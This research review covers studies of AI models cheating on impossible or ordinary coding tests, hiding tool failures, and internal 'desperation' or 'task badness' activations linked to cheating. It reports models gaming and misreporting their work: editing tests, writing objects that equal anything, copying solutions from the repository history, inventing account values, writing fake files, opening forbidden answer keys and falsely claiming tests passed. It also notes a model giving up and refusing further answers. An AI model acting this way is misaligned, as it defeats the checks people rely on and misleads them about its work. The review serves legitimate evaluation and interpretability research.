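Programmers check code by running tests, which compare its output with the output they expect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used programming tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large programs, and LiveCodeBench, a set of short puzzles. They altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example to 3 where the task description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one.

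Models were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting bugs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. Models cheated much less on the short puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

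Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5, for example, once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

| Change | Models and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting puzzles | 92% | 1% |
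| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models, conflicting bugs | 33% | 38% |
| An option to stop and flag the task | GPT-5, conflicting bugs | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and flag the task | o3, conflicting bugs | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but models then also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Stricter instructions worked less well on the bug-fixing tasks, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

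The option to flag a task changed the instructions and also let a model end the task by reporting the problem. Without it, a model that stopped and explained the problem received another message that its submission had failed. Some of the cheating in the main results therefore shows what models do when an honest answer doesn't end the task. But Claude Opus 4.1 cheated nearly as often with the option as without it.

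Some of the benchmark's altered test files are broken, for instance because they don't compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore left out 54 of 348 one-off bugs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. A model that edits a broken test file may just be repairing it, so some of the reported cheating may be less serious than it looks.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original bug was easier. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight newer models on twenty tasks, instead found that more models tried to cheat on tasks at the edge of their ability. These results may be compatible, because every task in ImpossibleBench is equally impossible to solve honestly, and a model has to understand a complicated program fairly well even to cheat on it.

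### Models from 2026

Newer models cheat less on some tests, though the improvement has not been steady. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively.

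Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating on ordinary tasks, which models could solve honestly. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which they confirmed that a model had cheated, on a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
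| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The most common way to cheat was to find the official solution in the program's stored history. When Fable 5.1 stopped cheating on a task, it often failed. It passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those, so a model can look less capable because it cheats less.

Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to program histories or the internet, so the models' improvement may not explain the whole fall. We also can't tell from these results how often GPT-6 Astra would cheat on a task it couldn't solve honestly.

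### Reporting a failed tool

An agent can also fail because a tool gives it nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts they could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, but the tool never returned a usable answer. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without any warning or invented a reason for withholding one.

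Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 14.1% of the time under typical working instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "Error" | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

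The model reported failure honestly when the tool returned an explicit failure message. When the tool reported success, the model had to detect the problem itself. Some of the answers counted as dishonest may have been careless rather than deceptive, because they included answers that repeated a garbled value as the account balance.

An instruction requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Only telling the model to check the tool's output helped less. The required line gave the model an accepted way to report failure, as did the option to flag an impossible bug.

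But a clear error message doesn't always lead a model to report that it failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files. When a model couldn't open the file it needed, it failed to mention this 62.5% of the time on average, even though its tools returned error messages. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some models that failed to download a file wrote a fake version and saved it under the requested name.

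Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which made it hard to report a problem. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of concealed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% in one DeepSeek model. The models in Guo and colleagues' tests could also guess or search elsewhere, whereas Sethi and colleagues asked for exact values that only the tool could supply. Telling models to report problems and not to guess reduced concealment, but the three models that Guo and colleagues tested this way still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures.

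### The "desperate" direction

Researchers look for changes inside a model as it fails by examining its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *direction* is a particular pattern in those numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present. They can also add or subtract it, which is called *steering*, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and then recorded its activations as it read them. The "desperate" direction was the difference between two averages:

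$$v_{\text{desperate}}=\bar h_{\text{desperate stories}}-\bar h_{\text{all stories}}.$$

They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the message changed.

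Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a task in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. The "desperate" direction was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

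Steering showed that the direction could affect cheating as well as correlate with it. Adding "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and adding "calm" reduced it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that "desperate" steering raised cheating from 5% to 70%.

The model's writing didn't always reveal the internal change. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it sometimes cheated just as readily, but its reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

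Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing, including the emotions of fictional characters. They don't amount to a lasting mood, but the model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so past failures can continue to affect it.

### When a task is going badly

Desperation may be too narrow a description. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general "task badness" direction in three smaller models. They compared the models' activations on stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and avoided emotional words. Activation along the direction increased as the number of reported failures rose to about ten, but it didn't change with other numbers in the same sentence.

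In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on ImpossibleBench and fell sharply afterwards. It stayed high in runs where the model kept failing without cheating. Of the runs without cheating, 73% reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs, so reaching that level did not make cheating certain.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then subtracted the direction while Qwen worked on one impossible task. Without steering, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. The table gives the amount they subtracted as a share of the activations' typical size. The last column covers only the runs in which Qwen didn't cheat.

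| Amount subtracted | Cheating | Replies to a failed test that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

At 25%, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts. Subtracting the same amount of the "desperate" direction lowered cheating only to 64%.

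At 50%, the model stopped cheating because it no longer recognised its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that the test had failed. It still solved the ordinary version of the task every time, so an evaluation with only solvable tasks would not have revealed the damage.

The other models behaved differently. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness raised cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it lowered cheating to 20%. But steering had no effect on a task where the model could copy a competitor's work and the instructions were unclear about whether this was allowed. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. Subtracting it reduced cheating, but adding it didn't increase cheating.

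Even in Qwen, the steering that reduced cheating to 39% was about ten times as large as the natural rise before the model cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that ordinary changes along this direction probably account for only part of the cheating.

### Repeated rejection

Models may also fail because a user rejects everything they write. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and ordinary requests. The researchers rejected each answer, usually with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model then rated the frustration expressed in each response from 0 to 10.

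After seven rejections, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more). The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's responses ranged from long apologies to incoherent strings of capital letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave up and refused to answer further messages that said it was wrong.

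Much of the difference came from the later stages of training. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress before developers trained them to follow instructions. After that training, Gemma expressed more distress and the other two expressed less.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection also affects what Gemma 3 27B does. They gave it either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The average rate of misbehaviour was 49% after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

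This result matters because the researchers changed only the conversation, without steering the model. The strength of the model's internal "frustration" and "desperation" directions just before each opportunity to break the rules helped predict whether it would do so, while the amount of frustration it expressed did not.

The same experiment gives less support to the idea that desperation causes the rule-breaking. Adding the "desperation" direction to Gemma slightly reduced misbehaviour, about as much as adding a random direction did. Jhaveri and colleagues used only small amounts of steering, so this is weak evidence against a causal role.

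### Retraining and error correction

Expressed frustration can be easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues retrained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles to prefer the calm response in each pair. This cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, including on other kinds of questions, without lowering the model's scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training it only to imitate calm responses didn't work.

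Retraining was better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the retrained model continued responses that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. Soligo and colleagues also worried that retraining might have taught the model to hide a state that could still affect its behaviour. They found that internal signs of negative emotion had fallen too, but warned that more capable models might learn to conceal them.

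Jhaveri and colleagues tried several other methods and checked whether the model could still correct mistakes. They gave the original and retrained models identical conversations with seven rejections, to make sure any improvement wasn't just due to calmer earlier replies. The second and third columns show changes from the original model, which had a frustration score of 4.6 and broke rules 65% of the time. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to repair a faulty step in a calculation.

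| Retraining material | Frustration score | Rule-breaking, in percentage points | Repair of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions in a calm tone, with practice at fixing errors | −1.5 | −19 | Better |
| Its own solutions in a neutral tone, with the same practice | −0.7 | −16 | About the same |
| Its own solutions in a calm tone, without practice | −0.8 | −12 | Slightly worse |
| Training in a joyful character | −2.0 | −29 | Worse |
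| Documents presenting failure in a better light | −1.2 | −39 | Much worse |

Training a joyful character and training on the documents about failure reduced rule-breaking the most, but they also made the models worse at correcting errors. The model with the joyful character noticed 25% of planted errors, while the original model noticed 41%. The model trained on the documents repaired faulty steps 23 percentage points less often and changed more steps that were already right.

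They were also the only methods that clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking caused by rejection. The others also made the model break fewer rules after neutral replies, so they seem to have improved its behaviour in general. As with the largest dose of steering in Qwen, making a model less sensitive to failure made it worse at noticing errors. Practice at fixing errors did not have this side effect, but didn't clearly remove the effect of rejection.

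### What kind of frustration the evidence reaches

Expressed frustration is easy to measure but predicts a model's behavior poorly. The evidence for internal frustration is stronger, at least as a description of how some models work. Researchers found patterns inside Claude and Qwen that strengthened when the models failed, and changing those patterns changed how often the models cheated.

In Hyvärinen's theory, frustration is a signal for learning, but these models didn't learn in that sense during the tests because their weights stayed fixed. Signs of failure could only affect what the models did later in the same conversation.

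Some people doubt that researchers can measure welfare in AI systems at all. Jhaveri and colleagues respond to an argument by Xiao and colleagues that developers shape both a model and the signs that supposedly reveal its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove those signs. A wrong measure of a model's ability eventually shows up when the model fails at real work, but nothing similar would expose a wrong measure of its welfare. Gemma illustrates the problem, since 280 pairs of responses were enough to change its apparent distress.

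Jhaveri and colleagues reply that they are studying *functional welfare*, meaning behaviour that resembles good or bad welfare and changes with the model's representation of how well it is doing. This idea is useful as long as it helps predict what models do. They propose checking whether different measures agree, whether those measures predict behaviour in new situations, and whether retraining changes more than the model's tone. Gemma only partly passed the first two checks. For example, all the measures moved towards distress after rejection, but they differed on which situation was worst.

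Some of the behaviour also has a simpler explanation. Seven rejections gave Gemma good evidence that its own reasoning wasn't working, which would make the answer key more useful whether or not the model was in anything like an emotional state. The steering results in Claude and Qwen are harder to explain this way, but researchers produced them by altering the models.

None of these experiments measured whether the models felt frustration, as Anthropic says of its own results. The directions came from stories that models wrote after learning from human text, which often describes people who become desperate and cut corners. A model that had learned how such people behave could produce the same words, internal patterns and cheating whether or not it felt anything.
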